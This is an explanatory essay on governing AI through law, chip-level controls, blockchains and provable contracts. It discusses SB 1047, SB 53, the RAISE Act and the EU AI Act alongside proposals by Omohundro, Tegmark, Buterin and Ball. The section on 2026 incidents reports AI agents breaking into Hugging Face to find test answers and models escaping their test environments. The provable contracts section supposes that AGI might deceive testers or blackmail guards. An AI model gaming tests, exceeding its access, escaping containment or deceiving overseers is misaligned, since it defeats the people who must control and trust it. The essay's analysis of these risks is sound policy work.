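# Governing AI through chip design and public blockchains instead of state regulation

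## What law, chips and public blockchains can each enforce

AI governance is the effort to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is statutory regulation, in which a legislature places duties on AI developers or users, and agencies and courts enforce them. To stop forbidden uses from running at all, a smaller group of engineers and researchers proposes building some of the rules into the specialised chips that AI runs on or into public blockchains, which are shared records that no single party controls.

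### Punishing a breach and preventing one

Parking in a street bay without paying breaks a rule, but nothing physically stops a driver from doing it. The rule works only if a warden notices the breach and issues a fine, and someone traces the owner and collects the money. The driver can contest the fine, and a judge could waive it. In a parking garage, a barrier blocks the exit until the driver pays. Nobody has to notice a breach or pursue the driver, but the barrier makes no exceptions, even for a parent rushing a sick child to hospital.

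Liability law gives companies a financial reason to design safer products because victims of harmful ones can sue, as the AI researcher Steve Omohundro explains in *Regulating AGI*. Lawsuits take years and juries are unpredictable, but Omohundro accepts that the system can cope with the AI that existed when he wrote the essay. He doubts that it can cope with more capable systems that could hide their origins. A court cannot assign liability without knowing which model caused the harm and who made or modified it. Part of this problem already exists, since people have downloaded Meta's open Llama models more than a billion times and anyone can alter a copy on a consumer graphics card.

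The choice between prevention and later punishment also depends on the size of the harm. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses limiting preventive monitoring to hardware that could cause harm too great for any later penalty to suffice, and leaving lesser harms to penalties after the event. That division seems sensible, because fining a bankrupt company can't make up for a pandemic, and trying to prevent every minor misuse would block a lot of legitimate work.

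Law can also act in advance by requiring a licence to train a large model. But if a developer trains one without a licence, the state still has to find and punish the offender. Chip and blockchain proposals are meant to address this weakness.

### AI chips, compute and the reference training run

An AI chip is a processor designed for training and running large AI models. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, using huge amounts of data, and running it means using the finished model to answer requests. Both consist mostly of calculations that can be done at the same time, which AI chips do far better than ordinary processors, as AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains. Data centres contain thousands of these chips.

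Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Compute governance means controlling AI by controlling who has AI chips and how they use them. Governments can do this with export rules and inspectors. Chips can also help enforce these controls through hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in a chip or server that report on, prove or limit its use.

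Chips attract this attention because they are hard to copy. O'Gara and colleagues point out that anyone can duplicate data and algorithms and send them abroad, but a chip is a physical object that a person either has or lacks. A few companies dominate the supply: Nvidia in design, TSMC in fabrication, and ASML in the machines that fabrication requires. As of 2023, high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced, so a rule aimed at them would not affect the chips in phones, cars and laptops.

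A reference training run makes the proposals comparable. In it, a developer uses 50,000 AI chips to perform 10^26 FLOP. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than that number of operations.

Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The H100's specification is 1,979 trillion FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, part of a research institute's public data on AI hardware. Peak speed usually halves when the number of bits doubles, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes, which gives roughly 10^15 with 16-bit numbers. Real clusters fall short of the specification, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. The example assumes 40 percent utilisation, meaning that the chips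 average 40 percent of their peak speed:

50,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 FLOP ÷ (2 × 10^19 FLOP per second) = 5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 58 days

Each chip contributes 2 × 10^21 FLOP to the total.

This is a large run by industry standards, though no longer a record. Leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips of an older type for 90 to 100 days. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, five times the reference run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that computing power equal to 16 million H100s was in operation at the end of 2025, so the reference cluster's 50,000 chips would be about 0.3 percent of the world's stock.

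Hardware also improves quickly. In November 2026 the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* that Nvidia's GB300 chips had each sustained 1.06 × 10^15 FLOP per second in training. About 19,000 of them would match the reference cluster, so a legal cap of 20,000 chips per cluster, written with the H100 in mind, would allow the whole training run on GB300s. A cap in FLOP avoids this problem but also becomes outdated, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute.

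### Digital signatures, trusted hardware and attestation

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce. The signer's software generates two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key for everyone else. The software computes the signature from the private key and a file, and anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the file. If a university signs a diploma file and the graduate then edits the grade, an employer's check will fail. A successful check shows that someone applied the university's private key to exactly this file, but it doesn't show that the student earned the grade or that the key wasn't stolen.

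Everything therefore depends on guarding the key. This is the job of trusted hardware, a protected part of a chip that holds secret keys and runs code that the chip's owner cannot alter unnoticed. The chip in a bank card, for example, approves payments with a key that the cardholder never sees and cannot copy onto a second card. Cloud companies use a more elaborate version to run customers' programs without being able to read the customers' data.

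Saying that an operator "cannot alter" a chip means that altering it would cost more than it is worth. O'Gara and colleagues warn that engineers did not design existing trusted hardware to withstand an untrusted operator with unsupervised physical access. Researchers have already found flaws through which it can leak information, and the electron microscopes that help attackers study chips are getting cheaper. A bank can tolerate an occasional cloned card because it detects unusual spending and caps the loss, but the owner of a large AI cluster might have far more to gain from extracting a single key.

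An attestation is a signed statement from trusted hardware about what code it is running. For example, a hospital that rents a server can ask for one before it sends patient records. The hardware computes a short fingerprint of the loaded program and signs it, and the hospital compares that fingerprint with the one for the program it approved.

Trusted hardware can sign measurements too. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay from the US think tank Institute for Progress, compares these signed measurements to a car's odometer, which let used-car sellers prove mileage that buyers would otherwise have had to take on trust. An AI chip generates its own key pair, and a registry records the public key. Meters on the chip count its operations, the trusted hardware signs the count, and an inspector checks the signature against the registered key.

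In the reference run, 50,000 chips would each sign for about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and the inspector would add them up. The total will be too low if the list of chips is incomplete. An operator who reports only 30,000 of the chips would submit genuine signatures, but they would add up to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well under a 10^26 threshold. O'Gara and colleagues treat such selective reporting as a separate problem and suggest verifying which chips are wired together as well as what each one has done.

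### Public blockchains, smart contracts and zero-knowledge proofs

A public blockchain is a shared record that no single party can rewrite. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* contrasts it with paper public records in city hall, where a corrupt clerk could swap a page. Many independent computers each hold a copy of the blockchain, and each new batch of entries includes a fingerprint of the previous batch. Changing an old entry changes all the later fingerprints, so the other computers reject the altered copy.

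A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs automatically when its conditions are met. Say Ana wants to buy a digital concert ticket from a stranger. She deposits the payment with the program and the stranger deposits the ticket. Once both are in, the program swaps them, so neither person can take the other's deposit without giving up their own. If no ticket arrives by Friday, the program refunds Ana.

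Programs on a public blockchain run as written, which can be a drawback when the code is flawed. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the code of The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, and drained about $50 million worth of Ethereum's currency. The developers responded by changing Ethereum's own software to recover the money, and most of the network adopted the change. A large enough group acting together can therefore rewrite a public blockchain, even though no single party can.

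Ana's purchase works because the money and the ticket both exist on the blockchain. A smart contract that pays a passenger $200 if a flight lands more than three hours late needs outside information. The network's computers can't observe the landing, so somebody has to report the time, and programmers call that reporter an oracle. If the oracle lies, the contract acts on the false report, and the blockchain stores it just as it would a true one. Using five oracles and taking the majority answer protects against one liar, but not against three who collude.

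A blockchain can therefore guarantee that a record exists and that a program ran as written, but not that an entry about the outside world, such as a report of an AI training run, is true. If a developer posts "this model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP" to a blockchain, everyone can see that the developer made the statement and when, and the developer cannot quietly revise it later. The number may still be false. An attestation from the chips would be better evidence, but people would then have to trust the chips and their manufacturer. Omohundro mentions cameras that have the same limitation. They sign each photograph as they take it, and the signature reveals any later editing but not whether the photographer staged the scene.

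A zero-knowledge proof can verify claims about a calculation without relying on an oracle or a chip maker. It shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the data behind it. In a standard illustration, you have a red ball and a green ball, and you want to convince a colour-blind friend, who can't tell them apart, that they differ. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them as they were, then shows them again and asks whether they changed places. If the balls were identical, you could only guess and would be right half the time, so the chance of twenty correct answers in a row would be about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince the friend that the balls differ, without revealing which is red.

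In the digital version, a server carries out a long computation and returns the result with a short certificate of correctness, which other computers can check quickly. A developer could in principle prove a fact about a model this way while keeping its weights secret. But the certificate covers only the computation it describes, and the developer could run a different computation in another building. IFP also judged in 2025 that proofs from cryptography alone were still far too expensive for AI.

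### From vending machines to AI chips

The computer scientist Nick Szabo described smart contracts at length in 1997, eighteen years before the launch of Ethereum, a blockchain that now runs them. He wanted to build the terms of an agreement into hardware or software, so that breaking them would be expensive or impossible even without a court. He pointed to the vending machine as an ancestor of the idea. The glossary article *Smart contracts* explains that buyer and seller need hardly any trust in each other, because the machine releases the goods once the coins are in.

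Szabo's more ambitious example was a car bought on credit. A digital lock lets the owner use the car until the owner stops paying, then gives control to the bank. Once the loan is paid off, the bank permanently loses access. Szabo recognised that the lock could shut the car down while it is doing 75 on the freeway. What O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing is close to this scheme, with an AI chip in place of the car and a licence in place of the loan. The chip works only while it holds a valid licence from a regulator, and the licence expires after a set amount of calculation. Offline licensing also risks a shutdown at a dangerous moment, since a lapsed licence would stop a hospital's diagnostic system as readily as a dangerous training run.

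After 2015 the term "smart contract" came to mean a program on a blockchain, and it no longer reflected Szabo's interest in hardware. Omohundro traces a line from Szabo through Ethereum to provable contracts, which allow an action only with a machine-checked proof that it obeys stated rules. The chip proposals share Szabo's principle but come more directly from hardware security and US controls on chip exports. They also face an objection Szabo raised in 1997, when publishers were funding research into processors that would enforce copyright against the computer's own owner. Szabo considered the loss of privacy and of control over one's own machine a serious drawback.

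### Four questions for every proposal

A rule still has people behind it after it is moved from law into a chip or a program. Four questions help identify them.

1. *Who writes the rule?* Someone has to choose 10^26 FLOP over 10^25, whether that is a parliament, a chip company or a vote among the users of a blockchain.
2. *Who carries it out?* It may be an inspector, a circuit, or a network of computers running a smart contract. Where a circuit does it, someone still has to keep the circuit safe from its owner.
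3. *Who can change it?* A rule that nobody can change preserves its own mistakes, and one that a single government can change may turn into a tool of surveillance. O'Gara and colleagues suggest chips that reject any update unless several international parties have agreed to it.
4. *Who compels adoption?* A garage owner can install a barrier because the owner controls the exit. AI developers can buy other chips or stay off a given blockchain, unless someone prevents them. IFP doubts that companies will even develop the necessary chip functions on their own, and asks for about $30 million of research over three years, with public backing.

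The Clipper chip shows that enforcement through hardware can depend heavily on adoption. The US National Security Agency developed the chip in the 1990s for telephone equipment, with a built-in back door that would let government agencies listen to calls once they had established their authority to do so. The agency set the rule, and the chip would carry it out. But critics attacked the threat to privacy and found weaknesses in the design, no law required anyone to buy the chip, and it never came into wide use.

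## California's SB 1047 and the arguments against regulating first

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. The state legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California and New York have since enacted milder laws with the same compute threshold. The bill is a good test case for statutory regulation because its text is detailed and several different groups criticized it.

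### What SB 1047 required

The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, according to the text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) in AGORA, a public database of AI laws. It also covered some models made by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on extra data), with thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

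The reference training run uses exactly 10^26 FLOP, so one more operation would meet the compute condition. The cost condition depends on what it costs to rent a chip. Running 50,000 chips for 5 × 10^6 seconds takes about 69 million chip-hours:

$100 million ÷ 69 million chip-hours = about $1.44 per chip-hour

At $2 an hour the run would cost $139 million and the bill would apply, but at $1.40 an hour training the same model would cost $97 million and the developer would have no duties under the bill.

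Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol, and be able to shut down the model and every copy under the developer's control. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill banned release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general.

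The shutdown duty alarmed programmers who build on freely downloadable models. A California State Assembly committee answered in its analysis that the duty applied only to models their developers controlled, and that downloaded models would contain no kill switch. The developer would have built and operated the switch, and the state's role would have been to punish developers who didn't have one.

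The bill also required cloud companies to identify any customer who rented enough compute to train a covered model, and to be able to cut that customer off. But it defined a computing cluster as having a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. The reference cluster peaks at 5 × 10^19 with 16-bit numbers and, on the H100's specification, at 9.9 × 10^19 with 8-bit numbers. Its operator would narrowly avoid the duty to check customers, even though the cluster can finish a training run of 10^26 operations in two months.

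The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's training compute cost for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model with a training compute cost of $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

### The veto and the laws that followed

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. A small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, while the bill would have put strict standards on large models even when people used them for basic tasks. Regulating only the largest models could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". Newsom did not object to regulation itself, and accepted that California cannot wait for a catastrophe before acting and may have to act alone if Congress doesn't.

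A year later to the day, Newsom signed SB 53. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the $100 million condition, as the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. All developers above the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

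SB 53 lets developers write most of the safety rules themselves, and the state can penalise a developer who breaks them or lies about them. The law does not ban risky releases or require an outside audit or a shutdown switch. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes this as a deliberate choice to start with disclosure and build up evidence for later rules.

New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047. Its original threshold combined 10^26 operations with a $100 million training cost, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate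 specificity". The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, closely follows SB 53 and also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce detailed rules. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of what the developer of a $100 million model could have faced under SB 1047.

The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, which the reference cluster would reach in under six days. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities are comparable, which partly addresses Newsom's objection about small models.

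| Law | Which models it covers | Main duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million revenue | Published framework, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Same two tiers as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
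| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP, or by designation | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Duties since August 2025, Commission fines possible since August 2026 |

Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* reports that Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring yearly outside audits. But in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The administration set up a federal review of frontier models in June 2026, but it is voluntary (Liu 2026, Federation of American Scientists).

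### Thresholds that go out of date

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, thinks that SB 1047, like most regulation, was fitted too closely to the technology of its day. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model of about the best quality then available, which reportedly cost only $6 million to train, about a seventeenth of the bill's cost threshold. That figure covers only the final training run, so it understates what the model cost to develop. But a threshold based only on compute would also have missed V3, because its training took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold.

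The policy researcher Dean Ball estimates in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a given AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper every twelve months. At that rate, a capability that cost $100 million when New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 will cost about $3 million when the Act takes effect.

Ball also has the opposite worry, that ordinary companies will train models above any fixed threshold as compute gets cheaper, and that some of them will be too small to cope with the paperwork. No single threshold fixes both problems. Lowering it keeps a dangerous capability covered as it becomes cheaper to train, but brings in more small companies. Raising it spares those companies, but exempts models as capable as the ones that originally worried the legislature.

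The usual reply is that governments can update thresholds. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to revise the compute threshold every year from 2027, although only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology will recommend changes each year and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them. The European Commission can amend its own threshold without a new Act. Updating helps when a number is outdated, but it helps less when developers start to gain capability from something the law doesn't count. Ball points out that many thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to a later stage of training called reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts that stage, but not the compute used to run a finished model, which is where Buterin saw costs moving.

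Disclosure duties probably go out of date more slowly. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they test for catastrophic risk and to review that description at least once a year, so the tests can change without a new law. But a developer with weak tests can comply by describing them accurately.

Ball would regulate the company, including its internal models and research practices, instead of the individual model. SB 53's $500 million revenue test is a partial step in that direction. A company can't avoid the test by training more efficiently, but a small company with a dangerous model still falls below the threshold.

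### Military exemptions

Buterin considers militaries the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster and expects any government that regulates AI to exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it.

SB 1047 would not have applied where it strictly conflicted with a federal contract, though it would still have covered the same model's other uses. SB 53 leaves "lawful activity of the federal government" out of its definition of catastrophic risk. The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU chose to make that exclusion, whereas California had little choice, since a state cannot regulate the US armed forces.

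This is a serious gap in the statutory model, but moving the rule into a chip would not automatically close it, because a government that can order chips with a built-in limit can also order chips without one.

### Capture, slow agencies and borders

Regulatory capture happens when an industry's leading companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares it to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could reach the market. The piece criticizes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who called in September 2026 for regulation to slow AI development. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the regulatory burden would strangle new companies, while rich, established ones could afford it.

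That argument is weak against the laws California wrote. A start-up that can spend $100 million on one training run can afford a compliance officer, and SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The argument would be much stronger against a licensing system in which no one could train a large model without an agency's approval. Industry influence over the content of the rules is harder to rule out. SB 1047 would have created a nine-member board to approve the agency's regulations, with one seat for someone from the AI industry, and would have barred members from having a financial stake in any company the board regulated.

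Agencies can also misuse their power against companies. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that the US government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and could threaten free expression. Londoño considers limits on the government as urgent as limits on the companies.

The complaint that legislation is too slow is easier to check. New York's RAISE Act will take effect eighteen months after the legislature passed it. OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, the same month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so lawmakers would have needed to revisit the bill almost immediately even if he had signed it. Letting an agency write detailed rules, as New York did, saves time later, but it also moves decisions from elected legislators to officials whom companies can lobby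 with less publicity.

AI laws can reach across national borders when companies want foreign customers. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, and the EU's rules apply to any developer who puts a model on the European market. A developer in Hangzhou who gives a model's weights away has much less to lose. Anyone in California can download them, and a fine from Sacramento would be hard to collect. A general slowdown in AI research would be even harder to achieve. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that it would require rival nations to cooperate, and reports that Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China.

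### Liability and the untraceable culprit

Liability avoids the threshold problem because it applies to harm regardless of what the model cost to train. But it is still hard to apply when a model can't be traced, which is the problem Omohundro raises. The drafters of SB 1047 foresaw this, and the bill would have required developers to take reasonable care that a model's actions, and any critical harm they caused, could be traced to it.

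Omohundro's partial remedy is a provenance record, a signed history of who made a model and who changed it. A cloud company would store a fingerprint of each model created on its servers. A social media site would check the record before accepting a post from an AI, and a drone manufacturer would not let an AI without a record control its drones. Omohundro accepts that no one can police every model on the open internet, and so places the checks where AI systems act on the world. This should work for posts and drones, but it would do little about an anonymous cyberattack, because the attacker would bypass the check.

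Buterin still prefers liability to most other regulation. Liability can't stop a military, but it is general enough not to go out of date. Buterin would place as much of it as possible on users. The user decides what the AI does, so a user who might have to pay for damage will want a tool that follows instructions closely, and companies will have a reason to build one. User liability also gives companies less reason to keep their models secret or monitor all their customers.

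Holding users liable is difficult because they may be anonymous or have no money. Buterin argues that the average customer of an AI company can pay damages and will demand safe products, but concedes that this isn't enough for a catastrophe. Someone with money and influence over the model also needs a reason to be careful, so he extends liability to deployers, who offer AI as a service, and to developers. His principle is that a company may build something it doesn't control, but if it keeps control, it should use part of that control for public safety.

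Buterin also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to cause a catastrophe. If an AI used a laboratory's machines to make a virus, the laboratory would be liable for having left them insecure. This partly answers Omohundro's objection, since the laboratory can be located even if the AI's operator can't. But the rule would be harsh on a small laboratory attacked by a system that no one could have kept out.

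None of this would cover the damage from a very large disaster. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* makes the same objection to insurance, bonds and compensation funds. If liability proves too weak, Buterin's fallback is a stronger measure, a soft pause enforced through AI chips.

### Private certification

Ball's alternative keeps liability but lets developers earn protection from part of it. A legislature would authorise private bodies to certify AI developers, under government supervision. A developer could then choose one of these bodies and agree to meet a higher standard of care than the law otherwise requires, and the body would check that it did. In return, nobody could sue the developer under tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, over a customer's misuse of its models.

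Suppose a criminal uses a certified company's model to write malware that shuts down a hospital. The hospital could sue the criminal but not the company. If the company had not joined the certification scheme, the hospital could sue both, and a court would decide whether the company had been careless.

Ball wants several competing private bodies because no one yet knows which methods of oversight work, and because a private body can revise its standards faster than a legislature can. But developers may shop for the most lenient certifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could choose which agency rated their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed. Ball would address this risk with government oversight of the certifiers and safeguards against a race to the bottom.

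The proposal is less private than its name suggests. Private bodies write and check the detailed rules, but a legislature creates the scheme and a government decides who may certify. The incentive to join also depends on the courts, because protection from misuse cases would give developers no incentive if they expected to win every case without it. The developers Omohundro worries about, whose models no one can trace, would have no reason to apply.

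### Voluntary safeguards after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find answers to the test. Anthropic and Meta also reported that models had got out of their test environments. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause in AI development. Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, replied that companies should build better test environments instead. The Anthropic and Meta models had internet access by mistake and treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Londoño accepts that OpenAI's case was more serious, but argues that defenders learned from it about a kind of attack they had thought impossible, and that a pause would take the best models away from those defenders while attackers caught up.

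Human error at several leading companies in one year is a reason to have outsiders inspect the tests, just as inspectors check the wiring in a new building even when the electrician is competent. Londoño is right, though, that a pause would not have fixed a badly configured test.

In September, six AI and chip companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation, though some questions remain open. Cato's position leaves room for legislation, and Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, favours a light federal law that addresses the main concerns without holding back innovation.

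The commitment is not binding, so a company under pressure from a rival can drop it. Homeland Security News Wire cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid while trying to catch up with Airbus. The example is also evidence against weak state oversight, because the US aviation regulator approved the aircraft after leaving part of the certification work to Boeing's own staff.

Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI said in a statement that the companies' voluntary reports are insufficient, and called for mandatory incident reporting backed by a power to investigate. California already requires incident reports under SB 53, but the requirement might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. Most of the law's categories of critical incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and the attack caused none of these. The remaining category covers a model that deceives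 its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the attack did not meet one or the other of these conditions.

Ordinary liability law could still apply to the attack. Courts have long asked whether a company should have foreseen the harm that its cars, drugs or machinery caused, and they don't need a compute threshold to ask the same about AI. The attack would also be easy to trace, because the agents were running in OpenAI's own test and the company published an account of what they did.

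## Provable contracts: actions allowed only with a proof

Omohundro and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark proposed provable contracts, which allow an action only if it comes with a machine-checked proof. Their main concern in *Provably safe systems* (2023) is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think at least as well as a person. Such a system might deceive its testers or blackmail its guards, but it can't prove a false statement, however intelligent it is.

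### From proof-carrying code to meta-contracts

The proposal starts with proof-carrying code, software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a stated specification. The computer scientist George Necula proposed it in the 1990s for modest properties like type safety, which prevents errors such as treating text as a number. The user doesn't have to trust the programmer, because the user's computer checks the proof before running the code.

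Provably compliant hardware is a physical device that can be proved to meet a specification. Tegmark and Omohundro give the examples of a plane that will not fly into buildings and an AI chip that runs only proof-carrying code. They compare the chip's rule to a law of physics, because a program that breaks the rule cannot run on the chip, just as a perpetual motion machine cannot work.

A provable contract uses secure hardware to check a proposed action against a formal rule before the action happens. It generalises the smart contract, but its author has less to foresee. Omohundro explains that a smart contract has to spell out what to do in every situation, whereas a provable contract only sets limits. For a delivery drone, the limits might be to stay below 120 metres and at least 5 kilometres from any airport. The drone's AI could choose any route within those limits and would submit it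 with a proof that the route complies.

A provable meta-contract controls how people create or change other provable contracts. It could set the vote needed to update a rule, or require every contract to obey local law. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that the highest-level meta-contracts might encode basic human values. Meta-contracts are their answer to who can change the rules, but someone still has to write the top contract and decide whether anyone can amend it.

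The 2023 paper and Omohundro's later essay differ on what needs a proof. In the paper, Tegmark and Omohundro propose that powerful AI itself be proof-carrying code. They consider neural networks, which today's leading models are, too messy to verify. A second AI would therefore extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. Nobody has yet done this for a leading model. Under the essay's less demanding proposal, the AI can remain a network that nobody fully understands, as long as a provable contract controls its access to the equipment it acts on.

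### Why checking a proof is cheap

A formal proof, like a sudoku, can be much quicker to check than to solve. The checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier lines by one of a few permitted rules, so a proof that is twice as long takes about twice as long to check. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker. They cite a complete checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, that consists of 300 lines of Python, and Omohundro cites another with 708 lines. A programmer could read either in an afternoon, which matters because everyone has to trust the checker.

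Finding a proof is hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. If each step offers two choices, there are 2^40 possible proofs of 40 steps, or about 1.1 trillion. Splitting the problem into two independent halves of 20 steps reduces the number of candidates to 2^20 + 2^20, or about 2.1 million. Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to be good at finding such splits.

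The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, took far longer to find than to check. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI model Claude after about six weeks of work in October and November 2026. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, a Japanese report on the result, the proof has more than 17 million lines, and one independent checker accepted it in about 28 minutes and another in a little over 3 minutes. A proof about a drone's route should be far shorter. A device could also remember which programs it had already checked, so that it checks each one only once.

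### A DNA synthesiser that needs a proof

A DNA synthesiser makes DNA from a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T. Tegmark and Omohundro want such machines to work only with a proof of safety. Suppose a biosecurity agency keeps an alphabetical list of 50-letter stretches from the DNA of dangerous viruses. The agency signs each pair of neighbouring entries to certify that nothing on the list falls between them.

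1. The synthesiser's secure hardware contains the rule: make a sequence only if none of its 50-letter stretches is on the list.
2. A researcher requests a sequence of 3,000 letters. It contains 3,000 − 50 + 1 = 2,951 overlapping stretches.
3. The researcher's software builds the proof. For each stretch, it finds the two neighbouring entries that the stretch falls between. A stretch beginning GATTACA might fall between entries beginning GATTAAC and GATTC. Since the list has nothing between those entries, the stretch isn't on it.
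4. The synthesiser checks the agency's signature on each pair and confirms that the stretch falls between the two entries. This takes 2,951 signature checks and 5,902 comparisons, about a second's work for an ordinary processor.
5. If every check succeeds, the secure hardware unlocks the pumps and the synthesiser makes the DNA. If a single one fails, the pumps stay locked.

When someone orders a listed virus, at least one stretch of the ordered sequence is on the list. No two neighbouring entries surround that stretch, so no valid proof exists and even the most capable AI could not find one. An attacker would have to steal the agency's key or tamper with the machine.

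This rule is so simple that the synthesiser could search the list itself. Proofs become more useful when a rule takes a lot of computation to check directly, such as a rule that it must be impossible to make a listed virus by joining a customer's last hundred orders. The customer's software would then do the hard search, and the synthesiser would only check the resulting proof.

The last step requires secure hardware because something must physically control the pumps. Tegmark and Omohundro want this hardware to contain sensors for temperature, magnetic fields, acceleration and other signs of tampering, and to erase its secret keys when it detects an attack. A synthesiser could need one of those keys to unlock its pumps, so an owner who drilled into the case would be left with a useless machine. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that this also gives vandals an easy way to disable equipment.

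A blockchain is better suited to the parts that many people share. It could store a fingerprint of the current list, so that the agency couldn't quietly send different lists to different laboratories. It could also run the meta-contract, for example by accepting a new list only after five of seven national agencies had signed it. A blockchain can't lock a pump, but if the action is a payment on the blockchain, it can both check the proof and make the payment.

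### AI-written proofs in 2026

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro admitted that AI was not yet good enough to verify software automatically. In a later essay, Omohundro still judged AI systems too weak to have much effect on the software industry, based on their results on Verina, a test of writing programs with proofs of correctness. In May 2026 the AI company Logical Intelligence (2026) announced that its agent Aleph had scored 100 percent on Verina and 94 percent on VeriSoftBench, a test based on real-world software.

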